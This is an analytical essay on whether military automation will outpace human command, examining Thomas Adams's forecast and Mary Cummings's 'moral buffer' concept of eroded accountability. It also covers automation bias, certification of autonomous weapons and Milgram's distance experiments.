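# Moral buffers and the decline of accountability in military systems too fast and complex for humans to direct

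## Adams's forecast that war would become too fast and complex for humans to direct

Armed forces use computers to find and rank targets, recommend responses and, in some defensive weapons, fire. Every such use moves part of a decision away from a person and makes it harder to say who answers for the result. Thomas K. Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel who had worked in special operations and military intelligence, forecast in 2001 that people would eventually be unable to direct combat at all. A few years later the engineer Mary L. Cummings argued that the interfaces through which people control weapons can act as "moral buffers", which let operators distance themselves from what they do. Either claim could be true without the other, because Adams was writing about whether people can control a fast and crowded battle, while Cummings was writing about how they behave when they still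 can.

A person can be "responsible" for a death in three senses, which road accidents illustrate. Felt responsibility is a person's own sense of having caused an outcome. A careful driver who kills a child who ran out between parked cars may feel it for the rest of her life. Moral accountability means that other people can fairly ask someone to justify himself and blame him if he fails, as they can with a driver who was reading a text message. Institutional accountability begins when the police investigate the driver and a court tries him. A reckless driver may feel no guilt and never be tried, while a careful one may feel guilty and also be tried, so evidence about one kind of responsibility is of little use in judging the others.

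A decision support system is software that sorts information or recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to a person, as when a program ranks a hospital's X-rays by urgency and a radiologist makes each diagnosis. Writers on weapons describe a person's position relative to the "loop" of decision and action. A pilot who must press a button for every missile is in the loop. A person on the loop can only stop what the machine is doing. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, in its autonomous mode. A sailor who has laid a naval mine is out of the loop because he has no further part in what it does.

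Under management by exception, the system acts unless the operator vetoes it within a set time. A gun might announce a target and fire ten seconds later unless someone presses "cancel". Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without seeking or heeding contrary evidence, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. For example, a drone camera picks up a lorry, an analyst identifies it, an officer approves the strike, an aircraft fires, and someone examines the wreck.

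### The steps of the argument

Adams (2001) made the forecast in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, and reprinted there ten years later. He began with the phrase "human space", which he took from Robert J. Bunker, a writer on security. It means the traditional battlefield of three dimensions and time, as far as human senses can perceive it. Adams argued that electronics took war outside that space, whereas gunpowder had only improved people's ability to throw things at enemies they could see and hear. Crews with radar fired at green shapes on a screen, and cruise missiles later flew missions that had once needed a crew. Adams's strongest example was the Phalanx, a single gun mount that searches for a target, evaluates it, tracks it, fires and checks whether it has hit.

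Adams argued that human limits would prevent people from directing future wars. Weapons would become too fast for anyone to respond in time, and he pointed to directed-energy weapons such as lasers, whose beams travel at the speed of light. Weapons would also become too small and numerous to follow, and Adams expected cheap devices "on the scale of insects". The journalist Paul Mann summarised the article for *Aviation Week* in December 2001, in a report that I. M. Esperto (2001) reposted on a pilots' forum. Mann highlighted Adams's description of a molecular computer the size of a grain of salt with the power of a hundred personal computers. The networks linking these weapons and devices would deliver more data than a commander could absorb, so people could not usefully intervene even when they had time. According to Mann's report, Adams considered automated information systems the fundamental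 development behind the loss of control.

*In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) quotes Adams's description of the human's remaining role as that of a supervisor "who serves in a fail-safe capacity" in case the system malfunctions. Adams expected even that role to shrink. He concluded that the new technologies were taking people to a place where they "may not want to go, but probably are unable to avoid".

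Adams predicted that autonomous weapons would search out and analyse targets, assist in attack decisions, select munitions and report the results. He added that the difference between a machine that assists in an attack decision and one that makes it "is a matter of programming". This seems right as a point about engineering. Where software already proposes a target and a person only confirms it, someone can remove the confirmation without inventing anything. Keeping a human in the loop is therefore a policy, which an armed force can change under pressure. But this does not show that the machine would choose well. Adams reported the contrary view of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that technology can equip the warrior but never replace him, and answered that computers had not begun to approach their theoretical limits. That answer is incomplete, because more processing power does not by itself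 enable a machine to tell a fighter from a farmer.

His evidence is uneven in the same way. The Phalanx shows that a machine can run the whole sequence for one task, destroying fast-moving objects that fly towards a warship. It provides little evidence of how a machine would perform in a street with civilians in it. Adams also cited the Senate Armed Services Committee, which in 2000 added $246.3 million to its defence bill to speed up unmanned combat systems and set targets for how many the forces should have. This shows that legislators wanted these systems, but not that engineers could deliver them.

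Adams's worry was about four decades old. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, warned that learning machines may develop strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before the action is complete. Anyone who starts such a machine, he wrote, had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He imagined a machine that plans a war by the rules of a war game. If the rules for victory do not match what the country wants, the machine may produce a nominal victory on points at the cost of national survival. For Wiener, the important human decision comes before anyone switches the machine on, whereas Adams's supervisor is in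 the much weaker position of watching while it runs.

### Too little time and too much information

Having too little time and having too much data are separate problems, though Adams presented them as parts of the same one. Solving one can leave the other as bad as before.

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, so that it will arrive in 50 seconds. If the crew need 60 seconds to understand the track, agree on what it is and fire, adding a second crew will not help, and a clearer display will help only if it saves at least ten seconds. The navy can detect the missile further out, decide in advance what the gun may shoot at, or let the gun fire on its own.

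Suppose an analyst needs two minutes to study a drone image and receives 100 images an hour. She can study 30, so 70 more pile up every hour, although none of them may be urgent. Three more analysts would clear the backlog, as would a rule that sent her fewer images. A team of analysts can keep up if it can study at least as many images per hour as arrive, whereas adding people would not rescue the ship's crew.

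A year before his forecast, Adams had proposed a way for humans to cope with excess data. *The Real Military Revolution* (Adams, 2000) imagined platoon and company commanders "flooded with data" as dozens or hundreds of robots reported back from a city. Adams thought that gathering all the data in one place and coordinating a response could be disastrous, even for a platoon, so squads and individual soldiers would have to decide for themselves. His model was Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of flocking birds, in which each bird keeps its distance from other objects, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and heads for the middle of the group. These three local rules produce an orderly flock without a leader. An army that worked this way would be hard to control from the top, but people would still make the decisions, at lower ranks.

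The 2001 forecast gives machines the decisions that the earlier article gave to corporals. The most likely reason is speed. Delegating decisions to squad leaders relieves overloaded commanders, but it does not help when a decision is due within seconds, because squad leaders react no faster than generals.

Adams also gave a reason to think that armies create some of the flood of data themselves. He borrowed the term "information pathology" from the military historian Martin van Creveld to describe a cycle in which complexity leads armies to specialise, specialists demand more information, and new organisations form to supply it and create further demand. Armies that overload themselves in this way can at least partly reduce the overload by asking for less information.

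Filtering software is now the usual answer to a backlog of images, but an analyst who receives 30 images instead of 100 sees only what the filter passed and cannot easily tell what it discarded. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, then matters a good deal. A decision support system can therefore clear the backlog while weakening the judgement it was meant to support. According to Computer Weekly, a technology magazine, it is an open question whether even hands-on operators keep complete control of their weapons when this bias is combined with faster decision cycles.

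### Whether the outcome is avoidable

Singer accepted much of Adams's forecast and added reasons for it beyond Adams's two obstacles. Unmanned systems save on personnel only if one person can supervise several, and people do this badly. Singer reported that operators' performance fell by an average of 50 percent when they controlled two drones instead of one. Designers then give each machine more autonomy to relieve the operator. An enemy can also jam the radio link, so even officers who dislike letting robots fire without permission want an exception for when communications fail. Another exception covers return fire, which people accept more readily than a first shot. None of these steps requires anyone to decide in favour of autonomous war. Singer also pointed out that people formally in the loop may have only a veto, and he read the Aegis shooting of 1988 and the Patriot losses of 2003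 as cases in which crews failed to use it.

These accounts describe pressure to take humans out of decisions, but they don't show that doing so is necessary. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, argued that people would stay central in all aspects of war for at least two more decades. He did not mention Adams, but his best evidence is a similar forecast that had already failed. In the 1960s American planners expected air-to-air missiles to make dogfighting skill obsolete. The forces largely stopped teaching air combat tactics and bought a fighter, the F-4, with no internal gun. In the first half of the air war over Vietnam, the Navy and the Air Force each lost one aircraft for every two they destroyed. The Air Force responded by improving its missiles and aircraft, while the Navy set up the TOPGUN school to train its pilots. Between 1970 and 1973 the Navy shot down more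 than 12 aircraft for each one it lost, while the Air Force's ratio did not improve.

The two services differed in more than training, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does show that military planners have dismissed human skill too early in the past. It is less relevant to Adams's central case, because a pilot in a dogfight is at the controls and has time to use his skill, while a sailor facing a missile may not have that time.

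Herr also described Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would be larger, noted that ground radars showed nothing, and declared a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the alarm. The episode suggests that short deadlines can leave room for judgement, though Petrov had minutes where a ship's crew may have seconds, and he had few data to sort and a good reason to distrust them. Herr concluded more broadly that as cyber weapons improve, it becomes more dangerous to have no person nearby who might notice that a hacked system is falsely reporting its own position or activity.

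Part of Herr's case is now out of date. He thought computers were unlikely to close many of their gaps with people by 2030, and gave the example that image recognition in a moving car could not reliably identify a traffic light. Cars now do this routinely. The argument that people will remain because machines cannot match them is now much weaker than the argument that people should remain because machines fail in ways that other machines do not detect.

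Herr also reported figures on attention that raise a difficulty for both writers. In an Air Force experiment, service members watched a screen and judged whether small aircraft icons were flying towards or away from each other. Their accuracy fell by about 5 percent with each ten minutes after the first ten, to 85 percent by the end of the 40-minute session. A weak electrical current through the scalp prevented this decline in a comparison group, but that result comes from one study of a simple task. The decline itself is well known to psychologists. Adams thought people would be left with the job of watching for long periods with little to do, so a supervisor who is there for emergencies may perform worst when one occurs.

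A larger objection is that speed is often a choice. A ship's defender cannot choose when a missile arrives, but an attacker planning to bomb a building can usually choose the hour, and may wait a day for a second look. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) wrote in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that how a battle is conducted is the commander's prerogative. They expected machines to speed up observation, orientation and action, but expected the decision that precedes action to still need a person on the loop. They also noted that one purpose of attacking from long range is to gain time. Moving targets are an intermediate case. A vehicle may vanish into a town, so there is a real reason for haste, but the commander can still let it go.

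Armed forces can also choose how many decisions their officers face. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2025) on wars from Ukraine to Gaza observed that precision weapons and drones create demand for whole organisations devoted to finding targets. When such an organisation produces more targets than its officers can examine with care, they run short of time because the armed force set that rate of production, and calling the shortage inevitable obscures this choice.

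Networks have drawn some senior commanders further into the fighting, the reverse of what Adams expected. Brookings' *Tactical Generals* describes commanders who use live video and communications to intervene in decisions that officers on the spot once made. This is hard to reconcile with a general loss of human direction, and it suggests that in slower operations too much human control in the wrong place is as real a risk as too little.

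The best defence of Adams's forecast is that an opponent who automates can force the pace on a commander who may prefer to wait. In *Moths to the Flame*, Rawlins concluded that people choose whether to deploy the machines, and perhaps whether to go to war at all, but have little real control afterwards. Klare, who writes on security, quotes the retired general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Hussain on "hyperwar", in which people give broad instructions and machines make thousands of individual decisions. The Nation reports that American strategists now justify using machines at senior command levels by citing the growth of sensor data and the speed of battle. Adams had identified the same two obstacles to human direction, but he feared the outcome these strategists support.

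The argument is serious, but it depends on what the opponent does and on whether speed wins wars. Ferguson (2025), in *Ghost in the Machine*, uses history to dispute that speed wins wars. When both sides fight for survival with similar technology, he argues, each escalates in response to the other until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome. If he is right, automation may dominate the opening of such a war but not its end. The evidence supports calling automation "unavoidable" in close defence against fast incoming weapons. In planned attacks, it supports only the weaker claim that automation is a strong temptation, which governments and commanders can resist if they accept some disadvantage.

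### What happened to the predictions

The only firm dates in Adams's case came from the Senate committee, which called for one third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned within ten years and one third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. The forces missed both targets. In 2009 Singer still described the Army's robot teams, in which two people would supervise ten machines, as a long-term plan, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme that year. Later evidence on aircraft is indirect but consistent with this. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2026) reports that about 150 aircraft took part in the American operation to seize Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, including a fifth of all F-22 fighters, as well as F-35s and Navy F/A-18s. Unmanned aircraft also flew, but the magazine warned that the United States has too few crewed fighters and bombers for a long campaign.

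The United States went into Iraq with a handful of drones in the air and no ground robots. Six years later, by Singer's count, it had over 5,300 drones and roughly 12,000 ground robots. The Senate's ratios did not measure most of this growth. Adams could have foreseen this, having warned in *Radical Destabilizing Effects of New Technologies* (1998) that straightforward extrapolation from current developments is "almost always wrong".

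His undated predictions were more accurate. By 2009 the C-RAM system was shooting down rockets and mortar shells in Iraq and Afghanistan without a human command, because there was no time to give one. Armies also now use software that searches out targets and assists in attack decisions, as he predicted, though people still formally approve many of the strikes. The insect-sized supercomputers have not been built. Overall, he was right that humans would stop directing particular functions, but he overgeneralized this to war as a whole.

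### Control and accountability

The passages from Adams that Singer and Mann quote are about who can direct a battle and do not discuss who should answer for it afterwards. It is easy to read a theory of accountability into them, because a person who cannot direct a weapon seems hard to blame when it kills the wrong people. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted the sentence closest to a moral claim, in which Adams supposed that future generations may regard tactical warfare as "properly the business of machines and not appropriate for people at all". He was describing a possible change in attitudes that would relieve people of the fighting, and the sentence does not address who would answer for the machines.

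Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, identified accountability as a problem that designers of military decision support systems should consider during design. Herr recounted a war game in which a participant asked who would be responsible if an autonomous system accidentally killed a civilian: the commander, the company that built it or the person who wrote the code. Adams's forecast makes that question harder only in cases where nobody could have intervened. The speed of modern war does not excuse an officer who had an hour to check a target but approved it in 20 seconds, and one has to ask what led him to approve it so quickly.

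## Cummings's concept of the moral buffer

An officer may approve a target too quickly because the equipment makes the decision feel less like his own. Cummings, a former US Navy F/A-18 pilot who became an engineering professor, studied this effect in the design of controls for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in mid-flight with a mouse click. In *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces*, Cummings (2003) warned that a "user-friendly" interface for such a weapon could create what she called a "moral buffer". Operators would feel less responsible, and might decide faster and without considering all the consequences.

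Her next article, *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), discusses weapons that need a person only when their goal changes, and swarms, which move people even further from the decisions. The 2006 article explains the idea most fully and applies it to any system that can harm people, including medical ones.

### What a buffer is

In 2006, Cummings defined a moral buffer as "a form of distancing and compartmentalization" that lets people separate themselves morally from their actions. The distancing works through an artifact or process, such as a computer interface or an automated recommendation.

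The psychologist Albert Bandura had already described moral disengagement, the mental steps by which people avoid blaming themselves for harmful conduct. They may appeal to a worthy cause, describe the harm in mild terms or compare it with something worse. They may assign responsibility to a superior, spread it over a group or ignore the results. They may also regard the victims as less than human or blame them for the harm.

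Cummings called moral buffers "conduits for moral disengagement". The buffer is part of the equipment or procedure, and disengagement is what the person does. Suppose an officer approves strikes from a list that shows each target only as a number. The list is the buffer, and the officer disengages if he tells himself that the software chose the targets. Another officer might use the same list and still feel responsible for every target. A soldier with a knife can disengage without any machine by thinking of the enemy as vermin.

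This distinction gives engineers something to work on, because they can redesign a list more easily than they can change an officer's character. It is only useful, though, if they can recognise a buffer before its users disengage. Otherwise the term just relabels the problem. The mechanisms Cummings described are best read as warning signs for designers to look for. She did not always keep to the distinction herself. In a later essay on drones, she applied the term to people's greater readiness to use deadly force at a distance, which is a fact about people rather than their equipment.

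A moral buffer also differs from automation bias, although the two often occur together. Automation bias affects what people believe, while a moral buffer affects whether they feel the act is their own. A clerk who accepts a spreadsheet's wrong total but blames herself for the error shows the bias without the buffer. An officer who checks a target thoroughly and correctly but feels the computer did the killing shows the buffer without the bias. Cummings thought training might reduce automation bias, though she noted conflicting evidence. She considered the loss of responsibility much harder to address.

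### Distance and screens

Cummings considered remoteness a key element of the buffer. American forces had recently used missiles in Iraq that could hit a target from more than 1,000 miles away, and she thought such distance probably "diminishes a sense of accountability". She relied mainly on Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, who holds that resistance to killing falls as distance grows. His scale runs from hand-to-hand fighting, knives and bayonets, through pistols, grenades and rifles, to artillery and bombers. Grossman reported that significant numbers of soldiers fighting hand to hand refused to fire, while virtually none of the people using long-range weapons did.

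Grossman's account of close combat relies heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian. Marshall claimed after the Second World War that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical action, and said he had learned this by interviewing whole companies soon after they fought. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of the calculations needed to produce that figure. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to interviews could not remember him asking who had fired. Grossman had other evidence, including the many loaded muskets left on the field at Gettysburg, which are consistent with his theory but could also be explained by misfires or by men falling before they could shoot.

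Marshall's figure, even if accurate, would not show that resistance to killing falls with distance. Riflemen may hold their fire because they are frightened, cannot see a target or do not want to reveal their position. Long-range weapons are usually fired by crews, who are supervised by an officer and face less danger than infantry. Supervision and safety could therefore explain their obedience as well as distance does. The milder claim that killing is easier when the victim is out of sight remains plausible, and Cummings also supported it with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments.

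Cummings's worry about long-range weapons was partly about time. Older cruise missiles needed months of planning and could not be redirected after launch, so the people involved had to deliberate. She feared that commanders would retarget the new ones without the same care. In the drone essay she wrote that finding and identifying a suspect and authorising a strike had once taken days or weeks and now took minutes or hours. *Killing Made Easy* (2012) makes a similar point about armed robots, which can act flexibly once in place, so commanders need not settle their use in advance. But haste is a separate problem from distance. A soldier at a checkpoint has seconds to decide about a car that is close by, while the planners of a missile strike may have a month and be an ocean away.

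Grossman also described emotional distance, which can come from seeing the enemy as racially or morally inferior. Cummings was more concerned with Grossman's concept of mechanical distance, in which a device such as a video screen or thermal sight comes between the killer and the victim. Grossman called the result "Nintendo warfare". Cummings thought that newer weapons combined both kinds of distance, because their operators were far away and used controls that resembled popular video games.

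Cummings conceded that police officers, medical staff and soldiers need some emotional distance to do their jobs, but she objected to technology that creates distance to "make killing another human more palatable". That distinction is hard to apply to a particular device. A thermal sight may keep a gunner calm enough to tell a rifle from a shovel, but it may also make it easier for him to shoot. A more useful test would be whether the operator still looks for signs of a mistake. A surgeon who covers a patient's face before cutting finds the work easier to bear, and nobody thinks she operates less carefully because of it. If a screen makes a gunner's work easier to bear and he remains just as careful, his weaker feelings are no reason to redesign it.

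### The computer as an agent

People who think of a computer as an agent can blame it instead of themselves. Cummings suggested that people can do this without realising it. She cited Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline cockpits. They found that people are more likely to see a system as having a will of its own when it has "low observability", meaning that it has a lot of authority to act unaided but gives its operator little feedback. An autopilot that changes the rate of descent without displaying a reason is one example. Pilots of such aircraft ask "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" These questions show that the pilots are confused, but not that they have stopped regarding the landing as their job.

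Friedman and Millett (1995) studied blame itself in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewing 29 male computer science students at a Californian university for an hour and a half each. Of the students, 79 percent thought computers make decisions and 45 percent thought computers have intentions, but everyone who thought computers make decisions considered those decisions different from human ones.

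The students then judged two invented cases of computer error. In one, a cancer patient received too much radiation, and in the other, a program rejected a qualified job applicant. The researchers varied how involved a person was with each system. In the radiation case, the system ran on its own, a hospital orderly operated it, or the attending physician oversaw it. Six of the 29 students (about 21 percent) consistently blamed the computer.

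Cummings cited this study to show that even educated people with a lot of computing experience hold computers partly responsible for errors. It does show that, but the students' reasons make the finding less worrying. When they blamed the computer, 96 percent of their justifications referred to its part in the chain of events, much as someone might blame ice for a car crash. When they blamed people, 80 percent referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. Most of those who blamed the computer therefore seem to have meant that it caused the harm, and to have reserved moral criticism for humans.

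The results also do not support the idea that people blame the machine more as automation increases. The students' judgements did not differ significantly whether the physician, the orderly or nobody was in charge, though a sample of 29 could easily miss a real difference. Friedman and Millett recommended that designers build systems to make clear which human is responsible for the consequences of using them.

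### The computer as an authority

People can also defer to a computer without thinking it has a mind. Cummings's example was APACHE, the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation, which hospitals use to judge when further treatment of a gravely ill patient would be futile. The score predicts well for groups of patients but not for individuals, and its designers recommended that doctors use it only for consultation when deciding whether to withdraw life support.

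Cummings described how such advice could become a default. As the score repeatedly proves accurate, overworked staff come to rely on it and treat the recommendation as a rule of thumb rather than as one opinion among several. The hospital then has, in effect, a system that decides by itself, although nobody chose to install one, and a doctor can tell himself that the computer turned off the life support.

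Suppose that 100 patients have scores that imply a 95 percent chance of death. About five of them would survive with treatment, but the score doesn't indicate which five. A doctor who takes the score as advice examines each patient for signs that they might survive. If the doctor takes it as a verdict and withdraws treatment from everyone, all 100 die, and the score then looks more accurate in the hospital's records than its makers claimed.

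Cummings presented this drift as a possibility and named no hospital where it had happened. Relying heavily on a score is not always a fault, because if APACHE predicts death better than doctors do, a doctor who ignores it may serve patients worse. The failure she described begins when the doctor stops asking whether a particular patient is an exception.

She expected the same thing to happen with weapons. In the author's draft of the 2006 article, Cummings contrasted the older arrangement, in which a commander decided to fire and a subordinate pressed the button, with future weapons whose controllers would be highly trained and free to refuse a launch. She believed a moral buffer would affect these more senior decision makers most. She explained this only briefly, but one can fill in the reasoning. An officer with the authority to refuse cannot say that he was following orders, as a junior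 sailor who fires on command can, but he can say that he followed the machine's recommendation.

### Sharing a decision with a machine

Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for people's tendency to try less hard in a group than alone, as when each member of a tug-of-war team pulls a little less than he could. Cummings thought the computer probably becomes one more member of the group, so people pass responsibility to it as well as to one another. If three officers approve a strike together, each may feel a third of the responsibility, or only a quarter if a program recommended the target.

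Moral accountability does not divide in this way, because three officers who could each have stopped a wrongful strike can each be fully to blame for it, however small their shares feel. The research on loafing also concerns effort on tasks. Cummings acknowledged that nobody clearly understood what happens to moral responsibility when people act together through computers, and she called for much more research.

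Large systems can also weaken responsibility by confining people to one part of the work. An analyst who spends her shift labelling vehicles as cars or lorries may never learn that one of her labels led to a strike. Because she never knew there was any responsibility to take, she has not shed it.

In her drone essay, Cummings wrote that lawyers, politicians and commanders could now watch the same video at the same moment and agree on the right decision, which she thought might lead to "safer, more ethical engagements". This argument for larger groups is hard to reconcile with her warning about loafing unless the effect of adding people depends on what they do. A lawyer whose job is to object provides a check, but an officer who merely watches may weaken the existing checks, because everyone else assumes he would speak up if something were wrong.

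### Advice to designers

One of Cummings's examples of bad design is a cartoon dog that served as the help feature in military software for planning missile missions, built on Microsoft Excel. The likely user was a well-educated, mid-career officer with the authority to choose both resources and targets. Cummings found it "curious" to give such a person a cheerful animal as a guide, and argued that the dog could add to a planner's detachment from the deaths he was planning. She considered the defence that a friendly interface relieves stress, but argued that making the task more fun is the wrong way to relieve it.

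The example shows how a buffer might enter a system without anyone intending it. Microsoft's office programs of that period came with animated helpers, so the dog was probably there already and the designers may have left it in. Cummings offered no evidence that the dog changed anyone's decisions. An experimenter could easily test this by giving two groups of planners the same mission, one with the dog and one without, and comparing how carefully they checked for civilians near the target.

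Cummings also advised designers to involve as few people as possible in each decision, to limit loafing. She recommended full automation only for tasks that need no flexibility and are unlikely to fail, and less automation where conditions change and no algorithm can allow for everything. She thought operators should stay actively involved, even if this increases their workload, because a fast system is of no use if it reaches the wrong answer. In her view, interfaces that demand very quick decisions need particular care and should not resemble a game.

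Parts of this advice conflict. Fewer people and less automation both leave more work for each operator, and an analyst who already receives more images than she can study will not become more thoughtful if she loses her colleagues and her filtering software. A designer can follow all of the advice only if commanders also accept fewer decisions per hour. Removing people also removes chances to catch a mistake. It might be better to keep a second reviewer and give him a distinct task, such as looking only for evidence that the target is civilian, so that he cannot assume someone else has done it.

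Cummings wrote that accountability in complex systems would mostly come from organisational structure and management policy, and she did not expect design to achieve much by itself. She cited a flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who had to justify their performance deferred to the automation less. That result supports her point about management more than her point about interfaces, because the researchers improved people's behaviour by making them answerable.

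### From feeling responsible to being accountable

The weakest step in Cummings's argument is the inference that people who feel less responsible may become less accountable. She wrote that if computers diminish a user's "sense of moral agency and responsibility", then "an erosion of accountability could result". Most of her evidence is about the sense of responsibility, but an officer who feels that the computer chose the target still approved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes responsibility as something people ascribe to an agent, so others can blame the officer regardless of how he feels.

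A moral buffer may even make someone more blameworthy. If he checks a target less carefully because the decision does not feel like his, the buffer explains his carelessness without excusing it.

Some equipment does provide a real excuse. *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (2016) argues that a command system can undermine a commander's agency itself, either by leading him to handle information as mere symbols or by preventing him from finding out whether it is true. The paper draws a comparison with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies by following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, without understanding them. A commander who sees the word "hostile" beside a dot and cannot check it is in a similar position. He may deserve little blame for the result, even if he feels terrible about it. This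 differs from a moral buffer, which may leave an officer feeling little about a result for which he deserves a great deal of blame.

Cummings's conclusion would follow if the people who judge the operator also thought that the computer had made the decision. A board of inquiry that believed this might discipline nobody. The students Friedman and Millett interviewed were judging other people's accidents, so they are better evidence for this danger than for how operators feel. But the interviews let them blame designers, operators and administrators as well as the computer, so students who blamed the computer could still hold people responsible.

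Accountability can also fail for reasons unrelated to anyone's feelings. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social Implications*, a set of slides for a course on supervising automated systems, lists four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified. One is "many hands", in which so many people contributed to a failure that nobody is clearly at fault. The others are accepting software bugs as inevitable, using the computer as a scapegoat, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Only scapegoating the computer is close to Cummings's idea. The other three barriers could protect everyone involved in a wrongful strike even if every operator felt fully responsible. The slides also mention the government contractor's defence, an American legal doctrine that can shield companies that build equipment to government specifications.

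Better record-keeping would solve only part of this problem. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the consequences. A complete log could show that an officer spent 20 seconds on a target, but someone would still have to ask him why and have the power to act on his answer.

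### Certifying weapons instead of relying on operators

By 2019 Cummings had come to doubt that human operators were much of a safeguard. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), published in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, she criticised many campaigners' demand that autonomous weapons remain under "meaningful human control". She found the phrase too vague to be useful. It might mean that a person launches the weapon, but she saw little meaning in a launch from 4,000 miles away. It might mean that a person watches until impact and can abort, but people are likely to get that task wrong.

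Cummings used two disasters to support her argument. In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One government investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away, and reviewers missed the mistake. The pilots over Iraq had little time to identify a moving, uncertain target, while the planners of the Belgrade strike had plenty of time to check a fixed one.

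Cummings argued that for fixed, well-mapped targets, missiles such as the Tomahawk already outperform pilots, and the most meaningful human control comes when someone approves the target beforehand. She considered the computer vision of 2019 far too unreliable for moving targets and wanted people to keep that task for the time being. She thought armed forces would be obliged to use a machine if one ever proved better than people at it.

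Cummings proposed replacing human control with "meaningful human certification" at two levels. A senior decision maker would certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Separately, the manufacturer and the armed force buying the weapon would have to prove, to international standards that did not yet exist, that it identifies targets and follows the rules of engagement significantly better than humans in similar circumstances. They would also have to show that it resists hacking. Cummings wanted the United States to stop indemnifying weapons manufacturers against accidents on the battlefield, which would remove one of the protections listed in the MIT slides.

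The standard is demanding, and she admitted that engineers did not know how to test for it. Systems that learn from data can fail in situations their makers never imagined, which are common in war. A weapon might beat human crews in every trial and then fail when it meets a kind of vehicle or deception that no trial included. Her assessment of computer vision will become outdated as cameras and software improve, but the testing problem will remain.

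The proposal revises her earlier view in some respects. In 2003 and 2006 she treated a missile with a range of 1,000 miles as a possible moral buffer, but in 2019 she presented it as a model of precision. She had once advised designers to keep operators involved, and later described people under time pressure and "overwhelming volumes of information" as very far from being in meaningful control. The later article does not use the term "moral buffer". Its reference list in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine includes her 2004 paper on automation bias, but not the 2004 article or the 2006 one. She also wrote that nobody who kills by accident "ever truly recovers from psychological suffering". If that is even roughly true, people still feel responsible once they learn what they have done, despite distance and screens.

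Other parts of her view stayed the same. In 2006 she had already recommended full automation for rigid tasks with a low risk of failure, and a missile flying to a mapped building nearly fits that description. She had valued the months of planning that older missiles required, and certification puts the important decision back in that slower period. The largest change is in where she looked for accountability. In the later article, she moved from her earlier question of how to make an operator feel responsible to the question of which officials and companies should have to answer for the weapon. This avoids the weak inference that feeling responsible makes someone accountable.

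Cummings also contrasts control and certification too sharply. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* reports that one early contributor to the debate meant "meaningful human control" to describe processes and rules, not physical control of a weapon. In that sense, certification is a form of meaningful human control. Wood (2025) similarly argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people who use autonomous systems as extensions of their own will can stay in control of them and responsible for them.

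Cummings did not consider whether a certificate could become a moral buffer. Certification comes between a commander and a death, and it carries official authority. A commander whose certified weapon hits a school can say that it passed every test, just as the doctor in her earlier example could say that the computer had decided. She described the line of accountability for choosing targets as "quite clear", but in her Belgrade example an intelligence agency supplied the coordinates, reviewers approved them and an air force dropped the bomb. Certification would make accountability clearer only if the certificate named the people who would be held accountable if it proved wrong.

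## Experiments on distance, machine advice and felt responsibility

Cummings's idea of a moral buffer depends on the claims that people harm others more readily from a distance, accept a machine's advice too easily, and feel less responsible for the result. Researchers have mostly tested these claims separately, on students and other volunteers who knew or could guess that no person would die.

### Distance from the victim

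Cummings's main experimental evidence on distance came from Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University. In the early 1960s he recruited men for what he said was a study of memory. The experimenter ordered each man to act as a teacher and give a "learner" a stronger electric shock for every wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram ran four versions that varied the learner's distance, with 40 men in each.

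In the most remote version, the learner sat in another room and the teacher heard only some pounding on the wall. Fourteen men (35 percent) stopped before 450 volts. When the teacher could hear the learner's protests through the wall, 15 stopped (37.5 percent). With the learner in the same room, 24 stopped (60 percent). In the closest version the teacher had to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate to deliver the shock, and 28 stopped (70 percent).

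Cummings reported that 70 percent refused when the learner was in sight, compared with 35 percent when he was remote. The 35 percent figure is correct, but the 70 percent comes from the version with physical contact. The figure for sight alone is 60 percent, so the gap between a hidden learner and a visible one is 25 percentage points instead of 35, which is still large. Cummings also wrote that these men refused to administer the shocks, but most of them had given many before they stopped.

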